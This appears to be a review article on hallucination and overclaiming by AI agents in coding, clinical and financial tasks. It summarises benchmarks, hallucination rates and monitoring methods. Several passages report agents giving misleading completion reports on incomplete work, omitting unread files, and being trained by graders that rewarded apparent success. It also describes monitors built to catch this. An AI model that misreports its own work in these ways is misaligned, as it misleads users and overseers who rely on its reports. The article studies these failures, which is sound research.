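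Many agents can delegate parts of a task to subagents, which are separate model runs that report back to them. Smyth and colleagues required delegation in 600 further runs and prohibited it in another 600. Requiring it reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, but raised the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports from 81% to 94%. The researchers conclude that delegation does not improve honesty. However, the share of all runs that gave the user a misleading report fell from 46% to about 31%, because more reviews were complete.

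The researchers chose large sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming, so the rates do not describe agents' work in general. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus models, which may have biased the results against those models. The judge was consistent, giving the same verdict eight times out of eight on 91% of the incomplete runs, but its verdicts could still be wrong.

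### Whether newer models do better

Anthropic's own tests show a large improvement. In one, a model must summarise a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, Fable 5 4.6% and Opus 4.8 3.7%, according to Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim to have completed a task. It also reports that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to assert falsehoods that it judges to be low-harm.

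The OverclaimBench results are less favourable for the same generation of models. Fable 5 produced a misleading report in 40 of its 100 runs, or 75% of the runs it left incomplete. The results probably differ because a failing test is visible in the session, while an unopened file produces no error message. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported explicit tool errors honestly but often missed silent ones. If this explanation is right, a model can become much more honest about failures it is shown without getting better at noticing what it has left undone.

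OpenAI has tried to train the behaviour away. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company traced false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that only looked successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. Smyth and colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so it is still unclear whether the newest models report unread files more honestly.

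### Hallucination or dishonesty

Invented values, false successes and explicit overclaims all fit the usual meaning of hallucination, but Smyth and colleagues separate overclaiming from hallucination because the evidence against an overclaim is already in the agent's record of its tool calls. That makes the error easier to avoid. Sethi and colleagues call false answers "dishonest", but neither study measured what the model believed.

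Some of the evidence suggests honest mistakes. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof to approve, in some runs it restated the flawed step in its correct form and then approved the proof. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and reproduced it instead of checking the text. Training may also reward overclaiming, if graders who see only the final report prefer one that describes the work as complete to one that mentions a gap. But a model could learn to overclaim without intending to deceive.

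A monitor is right to flag a report that claims 240 proofs when the trajectory shows one, whatever the agent's motive. The same comparison between report and trajectory is possible when researchers plant false completions in clinical runs. Omissions are harder to catch because every sentence in the report may be true. In a release check, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. To catch such an omission, a monitor has to compare the work with the user's request as well as the agent's claims.

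## Medicine: records, orders and clinical inference

Comparing an agent's claims with its trajectory is harder in medicine, because a good clinical note contains things that nobody said. Suppose a patient describes burning stomach pain that follows meals and wakes them at night, and says they have taken ibuprofen daily without food for six months. The doctor never says "peptic ulcer", but a note that lists it as the likely diagnosis is sound. A rule that flags every statement in the note that is missing from the conversation would count that diagnosis as a hallucination.

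### Inference and invention in visit notes

In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) at Augnito, a clinical documentation company, measured how much the rule for checking claims matters. A language model wrote a note from each of 100 anonymised transcripts of visits to doctors. A judge then checked the notes claim by claim, once under a literal rule and once under a rule that allows inference. Human annotators checked them too.

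| Check | Mean hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Judge, literal rule | 35.2% |
| Judge, inference allowed | 9.1% |
| Human annotators | 10.4% |

The second rule accepts paraphrases, brand and generic names for the same drug, and diagnoses that a trained clinician would infer from the symptoms. A claim still counts as hallucinated if it contradicts the conversation or gives a drug, dose, frequency or duration with no equivalent there. So does a test nobody mentioned or a diagnosis the symptoms don't suggest.

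The definition doesn't explain the whole drop. The second judge could also look up medical terms, and it searched all four sections of the extracted facts. The first judge didn't search all four, so it could flag a penicillin allergy in the treatment plan even though the patient had mentioned it earlier. That flag would be a mistake under either definition. The match with the human annotators is between averages, and two checkers can each flag a tenth of the claims without flagging the same ones. The line between inference and overreach is also vague. The researchers' example of overreach is a note that records a family history of diabetes after the patient denied any family history, which is a contradiction.

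Doctors also write unsupported statements. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians reviewed summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written them. The model's summaries had more omissions and inaccuracies, but the doctors' were just as likely to contain hallucination-type errors, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers: LLM-Produced Discharge Summaries Comparable to MD-Produced Ones*. The researchers suggest that some doctors included things they knew but no earlier note recorded, though faulty memory could also play a part. An agent has no such knowledge of a patient, so a strict rule requiring support in the record suits patient facts better than diagnoses.

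### A summary tool in seven hospitals

Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises a preprint in which Bodanki and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, a generative AI tool built into the record system of a seven-hospital group. The tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters, and on average it used 5.8% of the patient's available notes.

The researchers built an agent to split each summary into single facts and flag hallucinated ones. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on another five, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 facts. In the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts, or about seven of the sixty facts in a typical summary.

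The evidence shows only that a monitor flagged these facts, though Yesil Science calls them fabricated. Five summaries are weak evidence that the monitor is reliable, since facts from the same summary come from the same patient's chart. The rate also depends on how the monitor treated inference. Yesil Science doesn't give the definition it used, and in the Augnito study, changing the rule and the judge changed the rate by a factor of almost four.

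The 5.8% is also hard to interpret, because a summary can skip old or repetitive notes and still be good. But if a bleeding disorder appears only in a note the tool never used, the summary will omit it, and a detector of invented facts won't flag the omission. Regenerated summaries also varied. Only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning, so a doctor who has checked one version can't assume that the next is equally sound.

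### Agents that place orders

IP Insights writes summaries, whereas the agents in PhysicianBench also have to place orders. Liu and colleagues divided its 100 tasks into 670 checkpoints. To check an order, a script queries the record server after the run and looks for a new prescription with the right drug, dose range and frequency. For a risk score, a language model extracts the agent's figure, and code then compares it with the correct value. A judge grades the reasoning and the written notes against a rubric.

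| Agent's model | Tasks completed in one run | Completed in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.0% | 5% |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 16.7% | 6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 13.7% | 2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8.7% | 1% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 6.0% | 3% |
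| Grok-4.20 | 5.3% | 1% |

Stronger models have come out since. Clinical reasoning accounted for about half of the failed checkpoints, and most of the failures did not involve invented information. When Liu and colleagues examined GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 closely, they found that the usual fault was an incomplete answer, such as a plan without a dose or a follow-up test.

Two kinds of failure come closer to hallucination. The first is a statement that contradicts the chart. Opus 4.6 described a patient as not taking a proton-pump inhibitor (a type of acid-reducing drug), although the chart listed one, pantoprazole. The second is the most common failure in placing orders, where the agent writes the correct action in its note but never creates the order. This is a false success if the note presents the order as placed, but only an omission if the note recommends it. Liu and colleagues don't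 publish separate counts for these cases, so nobody can derive a hallucination rate from the table.

In one run, Opus 4.6 proposed a dangerous plan without inventing any data. The patient was a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands made too little cortisol because steroid eye drops and opioids had suppressed the signal from her pituitary. In this form of the disease, the body still makes aldosterone, a hormone that regulates salt. The agent took a raised level of renin, another hormone, as a sign of Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands themselves fail. It recommended fludrocortisone, which replaces aldosterone. She didn't need the drug, and it could raise her blood pressure and lower her potassium.

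The renin result was real, so a monitor that only matched values to tool responses would have passed the plan. The same laboratory search had returned an aldosterone level that was not low, so the trajectory also contained evidence against the diagnosis. To catch this error, a monitor has to use clinical knowledge to check the diagnosis against the laboratory results.

Agents sometimes answer without consulting the evidence. *MedCTA* (2026), a benchmark for clinical tool agents, includes a case in which GPT-5.4 wrote a fluent developmental comparison without calling a tool and got the direction of the difference wrong. This is a selected example, so it doesn't show how often agents do this.

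### When clinical tools fail

In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) took tasks from MedAgentBench and made the tools fail on purpose. Unlike the original, their version saves orders, so they could inspect the patient's record after each run. They used six kinds of fault: a changed search parameter, a temporary server error, an outdated result, another patient's results, a conflicting preliminary result, and a timeout after an order. A run succeeded only if the answer was correct and the record contained the required change and no forbidden ones.

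The study tested eight small open models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. On tasks that a model could solve when the tools worked, it failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of the runs with tool faults, depending on the model. These are not hallucination rates. An agent that honestly reports that it couldn't get a result also fails, because the correct data was still available by another documented route. So does one that repeats another patient's result, even though its answer is grounded.

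The timeout is the hardest fault to handle. In 60 runs, the server saved the order and then reported that the outcome was unknown. In another 60, it sent the same message without saving anything. When the order had been saved, Qwen3-8B with reasoning created duplicate orders in 51 of 60 runs under a simple retry policy, compared with 5 with no special policy. For the patient with low potassium, a duplicate would mean 80 mEq instead of 40. But an agent that assumes the order went through will sometimes report an order that doesn't exist.

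The researchers' remedy, MedGuard, sits between the agent and the tools. It checks the record for equivalent orders before placing an order and again after a timeout. One new order means the first attempt worked, and if there is none, MedGuard retries once. It also rereads test results from the authoritative source and checks that they belong to the right patient. With MedGuard, no model produced duplicates after these timeouts, and success rates rose by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points on the tasks each model could already solve. However, MedGuard relies on saved orders showing up immediately. When the researchers delayed them, all four models they tested failed all 60 of their runs.

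Written instructions helped less than MedGuard. A checklist for verifying patients, evidence and orders raised Ministral-3-8B's success rate under faults from 49.0% to 59.9%, but did not help Qwen3.5-9B or GPT-OSS-20B. MedGuard raised the three models' rates to 79.4%, 71.8% and 92.2%, respectively. A short instruction helped much more in Sethi and colleagues' test of failed lookups, perhaps because their model only had to report the failure, while these agents had to recover from it.

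MedGuard can also make an agent perform worse. On one set of additional tasks, Qwen3.5-9B's successes fell from 481 to 297 out of 732 with MedGuard. Zhan and colleagues found that MedGuard had replaced detailed error messages with a generic one, and the agent then kept sending invalid requests. They did not test a version that keeps the detailed messages.

### Whether medical training helps

In the main comparison, models trained on medical text hallucinated more often than general models. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) compares seven general models with four medical ones on seven tasks. It defines a hallucination as output that is false, illogical or unsupported by clinical evidence in ways that could alter a clinical decision. The median share of answers without a hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical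 models. The 95% interval for the difference is 18.7 to 31.3 percentage points.

MedGemma, a medical model, scored between 28.6% and 61.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, scored 87.6%, and over 97% when prompted to reason step by step. Gemini 2.5 Pro is far larger, so size rather than training could account for much of the gap. A fairer test would compare each medical model with the general model its developers started from. Still, physicians who audited the remaining hallucinations traced 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than missing knowledge, so training on more medical text might not fix them.

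BioMistral-7B, a general model with further training on medical papers, was also weakest at combining evidence from several documents. *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 962 questions about real discharge notes. It answered 74.1% correctly when the question came with one note, 62.3% with two and 38.9% with three. Liao and colleagues conclude that it mostly failed to combine evidence and seldom invented facts, since only 5.2% of its wrong answers contained fabricated sources. This may understate how often it invented facts, because they found factual errors in 98% of the wrong answers, and that category could include an invented operation.

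Both studies tested models that answer questions without tools. Neither settles whether medical training makes a model a better judge of other models' work.

### Whether agents can correct each other

Another common remedy is to have several agents work on the same case, in the hope that they catch each other's errors. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, compared a single model with three such arrangements:

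- Panel: three specialists answer, and a moderator keeps only conclusions that at least two of them support.
- Debate: three agents exchange answers over two rounds, and another combines the results.
- Hierarchy: three agents propose answers, three revise them and one decides.

Every agent in an arrangement ran on the same model. The agents answered medical exam questions and questions about a patient's discharge notes, and they looked for unsupported statements in discharge summaries. A judge scored the final answer and checked each claim in the agents' written reasoning.

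The 36 comparisons between collaboration and a single model covered four models, three collaborative arrangements and three tasks. The change in hallucination was too small to distinguish from zero in 24 of them. Hallucination clearly fell in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and clearly rose in eight, across the other three models. Task scores improved in 23 of the 36, so collaboration often produced better answers without better-supported reasoning.

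The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show one way this can happen. On the exam questions, the panel reduced the share of claims that a reference contradicted from 5.6% to 4.9%, but the share that no reference could support or refute rose from 14.7% to 17.4%. Some of these unresolved claims may be true, since the judge could search only a fixed set of medical texts.

The choice of model seems to matter more than the number of agents. Going from three agents to seven made little difference, but when Jang and colleagues kept the drafts from a hierarchy of Qwen3-32B agents and had a GPT model write the final version, contradicted claims on the exam questions fell from 9.3% to 4.3%. The researchers also showed each model its own flagged errors, and all but the smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, then hallucinated less. All the models ran with reasoning switched off, and the agents had no tools, so they couldn't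 check the patient's record for more evidence.

### Serious errors behind a low average

Published hallucination rates for clinical text differ partly because some studies count sentences and others count whole documents. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari and colleagues had clinicians examine 12,999 sentences from generated notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits contained a hallucination. These results may be closer than they look, because if each sentence independently has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, about 42% of 37-sentence notes will contain at least one.

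Some of these errors could harm patients, but neither rate measures severity. Clinicians judged that 44% of the hallucinations in Asgari and colleagues' study could affect diagnosis or treatment, or about one in every 150 sentences overall. In the emergency summaries, errors had a mean harm score of only 0.57 out of 7, but three scored 4 or more, which indicates potential for permanent harm. Hallucinations were most common in the plan section, which sets out the patient's next steps.

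The errors that matter most are those that change what somebody does, such as a wrong dose, a missing allergy, another patient's result or an order that was never placed. Some of these errors are omissions, which a hallucination rate would not count. Liao and colleagues give the example of an answer that lists two discharge drugs correctly but leaves out warfarin, which prevents blood clots. In the notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, omissions were more than twice as common as hallucinations.

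The average success rate can improve while serious errors become more common. On one set of MedToolFault tasks, MedGuard raised Ministral-3-8B's success rate by about 23 points. But among the 504 runs that required an order, the number with a forbidden change to the record, such as a duplicate or an order for the wrong patient, rose from 172 to 307. Conversely, in the tasks where Qwen3.5-9B got stuck on generic error messages, its forbidden changes fell from 12 to zero, but it never placed many of the required orders.

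Harm also depends on whether a doctor catches the error. NYU Langone Health tried an AI summary tool on 100 hospital admissions, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of the physician-written summaries, but senior doctors who later reviewed both flagged more inaccuracies in the AI versions. If polished drafts get less scrutiny, a hospital needs to measure serious errors both in the draft and after the first doctor's review.

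## Finance: figures without a source and decisions that flip

A simple range check would reject a potassium level of 31 mEq/L because it is impossible in a living patient, but few financial figures have such limits. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for ten current share prices without giving it any market data. The model gave Amazon's price as $3,400 when the shares were trading at $254.21. Its answer matches prices from before Amazon split its stock, so it was probably correct at one time. When a live quote was included in its input, the model got all ten prices right.

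An agent can also copy a figure correctly from a genuine filing and still give a false answer if it gets the figure's company, period, unit or accounting basis wrong. A quarter's revenue looks like a smaller company's annual revenue, and an amount in thousands of dollars looks like an amount in dollars.

### Right figures with the wrong meaning

*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents for this kind of error with 540 questions about a fixed collection of 2,163 documents from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). One question was how many shares the investment group Point72 held in the games company Take-Two Interactive at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number appears in a filing, but it is the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

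NumTrace traces each number in an answer to the passage it came from and applies three checks. The value check compares the digits and repeats any arithmetic. The binding check compares what the number refers to: the entity, accounting concept, period, unit and scope (for example, one firm or a whole group). The support check asks whether the cited source is authoritative and backs both the number and its meaning. If a number passes the value check but fails the binding check, Zhu and colleagues call it "right number, wrong account". Their agents made these errors, among others:

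| Failure | What the agent reported | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | ExxonMobil's long-term debt due within a year (4,892) as its current debt | 4,955 |
| Period | A Microsoft debt figure from a first-quarter report (7,832) as the year-end figure | 9,227 |
| Unit | A JPMorgan deferred-pay figure as $0.54 million | $542 |

These errors affected 5.3% of the figures that the researchers could score for GPT-6 Astra, 6.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 14.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Depending on the agent, they made up 68% to 82% of the figures that failed any check. The agents did worst on questions about a group's combined holdings, where about 91% of figures passed the value check but fewer than half passed the binding check. A monitor that only searches the trajectory for each number would miss most of these errors.

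Despite its name, the category also includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Without those cases, it still covers 54% to 72% of the remaining failures. The group results come from only nine groups. The agents could also retrieve only a limited number of passages, so they sometimes lacked the evidence they needed.

The automatic scorer also made mistakes. When the researchers fixed its bugs, Claude's pass rate on the binding check rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although the answers hadn't changed. A financial analyst then reviewed a sample of the results and put the pass rate across all three agents at 88.0%, close to the corrected scorer's 90.6%.

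### Checking each claim in two stages

NumTrace needs a reference answer for every question, but many real requests have no single correct answer. For example, one user asked an agent to analyse the fundamentals of the toy company Pop Mart. In *AgenticFinBench*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) developed a way to check the facts in answers to such requests. They collected 230 real requests, 189 in Chinese and 41 in English, and gave them to 18 agent configurations, each combining a model, a harness and a level of reasoning effort.

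A language model first splits each answer into single factual claims, leaving out forecasts, opinions and recommendations. A claim about a number must name the company and the metric, and keep any unit and period the answer gave.

An auditing agent then checks whether the trajectory supports the whole claim. Tool results, retrieved text and calculations from retrieved figures count as support, but the audited agent's own reasoning does not. The auditor also checks whether the claim is true, searching for outside evidence if the trajectory doesn't contain enough to decide. It marks a claim as refuted only if evidence for the same period contradicts it. A claim counts as hallucinated only if the trajectory does not support it and the evidence refutes it.

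| Outcome | Supported by trajectory | Truth check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Yes | Any result | Inflation averaged about 3% from 1915 to 1970 |
| Verified but ungrounded | No | Confirmed | The cost of capital includes lenders' interest and investors' required return |
| Unverified | No | Unsettled | Core property yields 5% to 5.5% when interest rates are high |
| Hallucinated | No | Refuted | Pop Mart's shares have risen 16.6% this year |

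Pop Mart's shares had in fact fallen by about 17%. The agent made the error even though it had retrieved a report of an 18% fall.

Financial experts labelled samples of the claims. The auditor agreed with their final labels about 92% of the time in both stages, roughly as often as the experts agreed with each other. Because hallucinations are so rare, this overall agreement is weak evidence of how well the auditor identifies them. The researchers rechecked every refuted claim, which should correct some that were wrongly refuted but would not find errors that the auditor missed.

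### How a small claim rate becomes a large response rate

Depending on the configuration, 0.03% to 2.38% of claims were hallucinated, but 0.9% to 47.0% of responses contained at least one hallucination. The rate per response is higher because each response contains dozens of claims, just as the rate per clinical note is higher than the rate per sentence.

| Model and harness | Claims per response | Hallucinated claims | Responses with a hallucination |
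|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 32.1 | 0.03% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code CLI | 56.0 | 0.40% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, WorkBuddy | 41.6 | 0.92% | 27.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Pi | 126.8 | 0.62% | 41.7% |
| DuMate, DuMate CLI | 38.7 | 2.38% | 41.7% |
| Seed-2.1-pro, Trae Work | 49.0 | 2.13% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash hallucinated a smaller share of its claims on the Pi harness than on WorkBuddy, but its responses on Pi contained three times as many claims, so more of them had at least one hallucination. If each of 127 claims in a response independently had a 0.62% chance of being hallucinated, about 55% of responses would contain a hallucination. The actual share was 41.7%, which suggests that the errors cluster in some responses.

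The two highest claim rates, for DuMate and Seed-2.1-pro, are less certain than the others because the researchers had only partial records for both. If a tool response is missing, the auditor can't tell whether the agent invented a false figure or copied it from a source. Among the other 16 configurations, the highest rates were 0.92% of claims and 41.7% of responses.

### True claims without support

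A simpler monitor could skip the truth check and flag every claim that the trajectory does not support. Zhou and colleagues calculated that 43% to 91% of its flags would be false alarms because the claims were true. For GPT-6 Astra, the monitor would flag about 1,190 of 7,380 claims and find two hallucinations.

As with patient facts and diagnoses, a rule requiring support suits some claims better than others. For example, a firm may want a source for every share price, but probably not for the definition of the cost of capital.

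The harness has a large effect on the share of true claims that lack support. Zhou and colleagues compared three models on three harnesses. For Claude Opus 5.5, the share was 12% on Pi, 17% on Codex CLI and 47% on DSH. After removing the differences between questions, the researchers found that the harness explained 28.6% of the variation in this share and the model explained 8.8%. This is plausible because the harness determines which tools the model has and whether it searches at all. However, the harnesses differed in their instructions, tools and settings, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these mattered.

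The 28.6% figure is for true claims without support, so it does not show that the harness explains more of the variation in hallucinations than the model does. For the benchmark's overall quality score, the model explained slightly more of the variation than the harness (3.7% versus 2.4%).

Missing support is also a poor guide to where hallucinations occur. On the simplest questions, an average of 36% of claims were true but unsupported, compared with 13% on the most complex. But the share of responses with a hallucination rose from 12.2% on the simplest questions to 19.6% on the most complex. The agents seem to have answered many of the simplest questions from memory, usually correctly.

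### What financial training can do to a model

The medical models in the previous section hallucinated more than general ones, but they also tended to be smaller. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) held model size constant by testing the same small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, before and after financial training. Li and Liu trained one version on 1,000 examples of financial writing, and another on the same examples plus 500 questions about finance and 2,000 calculation exercises. The original model and both trained versions then summarised 240 financial passages.

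Automatic rules searched the summaries for unsupported content at three levels of detectability:

- Overt: an amount with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion", which a search for currency symbols can find.
- Covert-explicit: a quantity without a currency, such as "3.3 billion", which a monitor has to extract and compare with the source.
- Covert-implicit: a claim such as "maintained stable debt levels", which a monitor has to understand before it can check it.

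| Version | Overt | Covert-explicit | Covert-implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Trained on writing | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| Trained on writing, questions and calculations | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

The levels overlap. For example, "USD 3.3 billion" can count as both overt and covert-explicit. The rules also flagged some faithful copies and paraphrases, and Li and Liu attribute most of the original model's 17.9% to these.

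The most reliable comparison uses the 120 passages that contained no absolute amounts, because a model must have invented any amount in its summaries of them. The original model gave a currency amount in 0.8% of these summaries, the version trained on writing in 96.7%, and the version with all the training in 90.0%.

The trained versions had apparently memorised stock phrases and figures. The one trained on writing put "operating cash flow of USD" in 97% of its summaries and "USD 3.3 billion" in 37%. One passage gave data centre revenue growth of 142% and no amounts, but its summary reported revenue of USD 1.3 billion and growth of 13%.

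Li and Liu conclude that the calculation exercises made hallucination worse, but their detailed results only partly support this. The increase in overt hallucinations came entirely from synthetic passages that contained amounts, where the rate rose from 58.8% to 95.0%. On excerpts from real annual reports, the rate fell from 90% to 70% without amounts and from 90% to 85% with them. The study also tested only one small model, trained on partly synthetic data. It shows that financial training can teach a model to invent figures, but it doesn't measure how often commercial financial models do so.

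### Errors that come from the source

*AgenticFinBench* does not count errors that an agent copies from a source as hallucinations. For example, the 3% inflation figure came from someone's reading notes on a book, while the book gives about 2.5%. For Claude Opus 5.5 on Claude Code CLI, the auditor refuted 40 grounded claims as well as about 50 hallucinated ones, so the hallucination rate covers only a little over half of the false claims the auditor found.

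The definition also excludes claims that the auditor could not settle, which made up between 0.7% and 26% of all claims. Since the audit skips forecasts and recommendations, an agent could give unsound advice without raising its hallucination rate. Omitting important information doesn't raise the rate either, although the benchmark scores completeness separately.

A copied error can also get past a monitor that checks answers against the same source. In a live test, Rajpurohit and colleagues asked their system about Nvidia's revenue. It answered with sample figures for the chip maker AMD, and its validator approved the answer because every number matched the system's notes.

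They then took passages for 60 questions about company filings and changed one figure in each. Checking Mistral-7B's answers against the altered passages caught 35% of the errors, and checking them against the originals caught 77%. The 77% is an upper limit, because a real monitor could not identify the correct copy.

Agents can make such errors more likely by choosing weak sources. Dai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Hallucination Costs Millions*, tested 17 models on CAIA, a set of 178 questions about cryptocurrency. The models had 23 tools, including web search and tools that read blockchains, the public ledgers of cryptocurrency transactions. Google and Twitter searches made up 55.5% of their tool calls, and specialised blockchain tools made up 35.6%.

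One question was how many tokens people had launched in a given month on Pump.fun, a site for creating cryptocurrencies. A single call to a blockchain data service would have returned the answer, but none of the 17 models made that call. They searched the web instead, found outdated blog posts and social media speculation, and answered incorrectly.

The best model, GPT-5, answered 67.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 80% for junior analysts, who did only a tenth of the tasks. The share of calls that were searches does not show how often searching was a mistake, since some questions may need a search and a failed search often leads to another. The lead researchers work for a company that builds AI for cryptocurrency users. The results are for 2025 models, and current agents may choose their tools better.

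Some newer models still act on weak evidence when they have no other evidence. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026), three models managed 300 shares and had to buy, sell or hold. When their prompt included one unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts, the DeepSeek and Gemini models sold every time, and a model called Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding. Given two other reports, Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions and usually wrote that the news needed confirmation.

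### Summaries that change the decision

A decision can also change even when every statement behind it is accurate. Financial filings are long, so one model may summarise them before another decides what they mean for investors. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement on 300 quarterly report sections and 297 earnings call transcripts, all from large US companies.

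GPT-5.4-mini reduced each document to bullet points about 4% as long as the original. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 then read either the original or the summary and judged the outlook as bearish, neutral or bullish, roughly equivalent to sell, hold or buy. The researchers also measured how often a model changed its judgement when it read the same text again.

| Document | Judgement changed on rereading the original | Judgement changed on reading the summary |
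|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports | 7.0% | 31.5% |
| Earnings calls | 5.7% | 24.9% |

Summarising therefore changed the judgement more than four times as often as rereading did.

One cause is that summaries tend to keep the headline results and drop the caveats and comparisons that put them in context. Caveats and comparisons made up 25% of the facts in the quarterly reports but only 9% of those in the summaries. On one earnings call, for example, Lockheed Martin's managers described a missile-defence opportunity but said they could not yet put a figure on it. A summary that mentioned only the opportunity would be accurate but too optimistic.

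Lee and colleagues took summaries of quarterly reports that had changed the judgement and added the missing context back. The original judgement returned in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of other omitted facts. Missing context therefore explains some of the changes, but probably not most. The researchers did not count false statements in the summaries, so ordinary hallucinations may explain some of the rest.

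When the summarising model was told to keep caveats and comparisons, the rate of changes fell to 21.2% for quarterly reports. For earnings calls it fell only to 22.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. In a more elaborate method, two models wrote summaries and an agent chose the one that the source supported best. This lowered the rates to 19.5% for quarterly reports and 19.9% for earnings calls, which was not clearly better than the instruction alone.

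A changed judgement is not necessarily worse, because the judgement based on the full document may itself be wrong. However, Lee and colleagues also tested summaries in a commercial product that forecasts share returns, and its forecasts were less accurate with ordinary summaries than with the full documents. The product now uses the more elaborate method when a summary changes the judgement, and keeps the original document if the disagreement remains. Comparing the judgements can catch changes that a sentence-by-sentence fact check would miss, but a model still has to read the full document.

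## Whether reliability differs between fields, and why

The same model can hallucinate far more in one field than in another. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked the same models questions from four fields and found hallucination rates up to 41 percentage points higher in medicine than in law. But the gap disappeared for one of those models, Claude Opus 4.5, when it could search the web. An agent's reliability probably depends less on the subject itself than on what the agent can look up and whether it gets a signal when a step fails.

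### Why separate studies cannot be ranked

Clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in one set of generated medical notes. *AgenticFinBench* found them in 0.03% to 2.38% of the claims in financial answers, and an earlier test of legal research tools found rates of 17% to 33%. These studies measured different things, so the much higher rates in law may not mean that tools are less reliable there.

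A measured hallucination rate can depend heavily on how hallucination is defined. If *AgenticFinBench* had counted every unsupported claim as hallucinated, instead of only those that other evidence refuted, GPT-6 Astra's rate would have been 16% rather than 0.03%. The rate also depends on whether claims or responses are counted, since a small rate per claim can mean that nearly half of all responses contain an error.

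Tasks also differ between fields. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) points out that models hallucinate less when they choose from fixed options than when they write freely. A multiple-choice medical exam and a legal memo would therefore give different hallucination rates even if the model had learned both subjects equally well. The legal test also dates from 2025 or earlier, while *AgenticFinBench* used models from late 2026, so any difference between their results may reflect the generation of model as well as the field.

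### The same models in four fields

HalluHard removes some of these differences. It has 250 opening questions in each of three fields (legal cases, medical guidelines and research papers) and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. The model under test must cite a source for every factual claim.

A judge then looks up the sources, reading the full text where it can. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge instead looks for invented packages, imports and functions, and counts the whole answer as hallucinated if it finds one. The programming rates are therefore not comparable with those for the other three fields.

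| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming (per answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% |

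The rates are high partly because the questions are difficult, and partly because a true claim counts against the model if the cited source doesn't support it. Stronger models have come out since. Still, without web search, all 15 configurations did better on the legal questions than on the medical or research ones.

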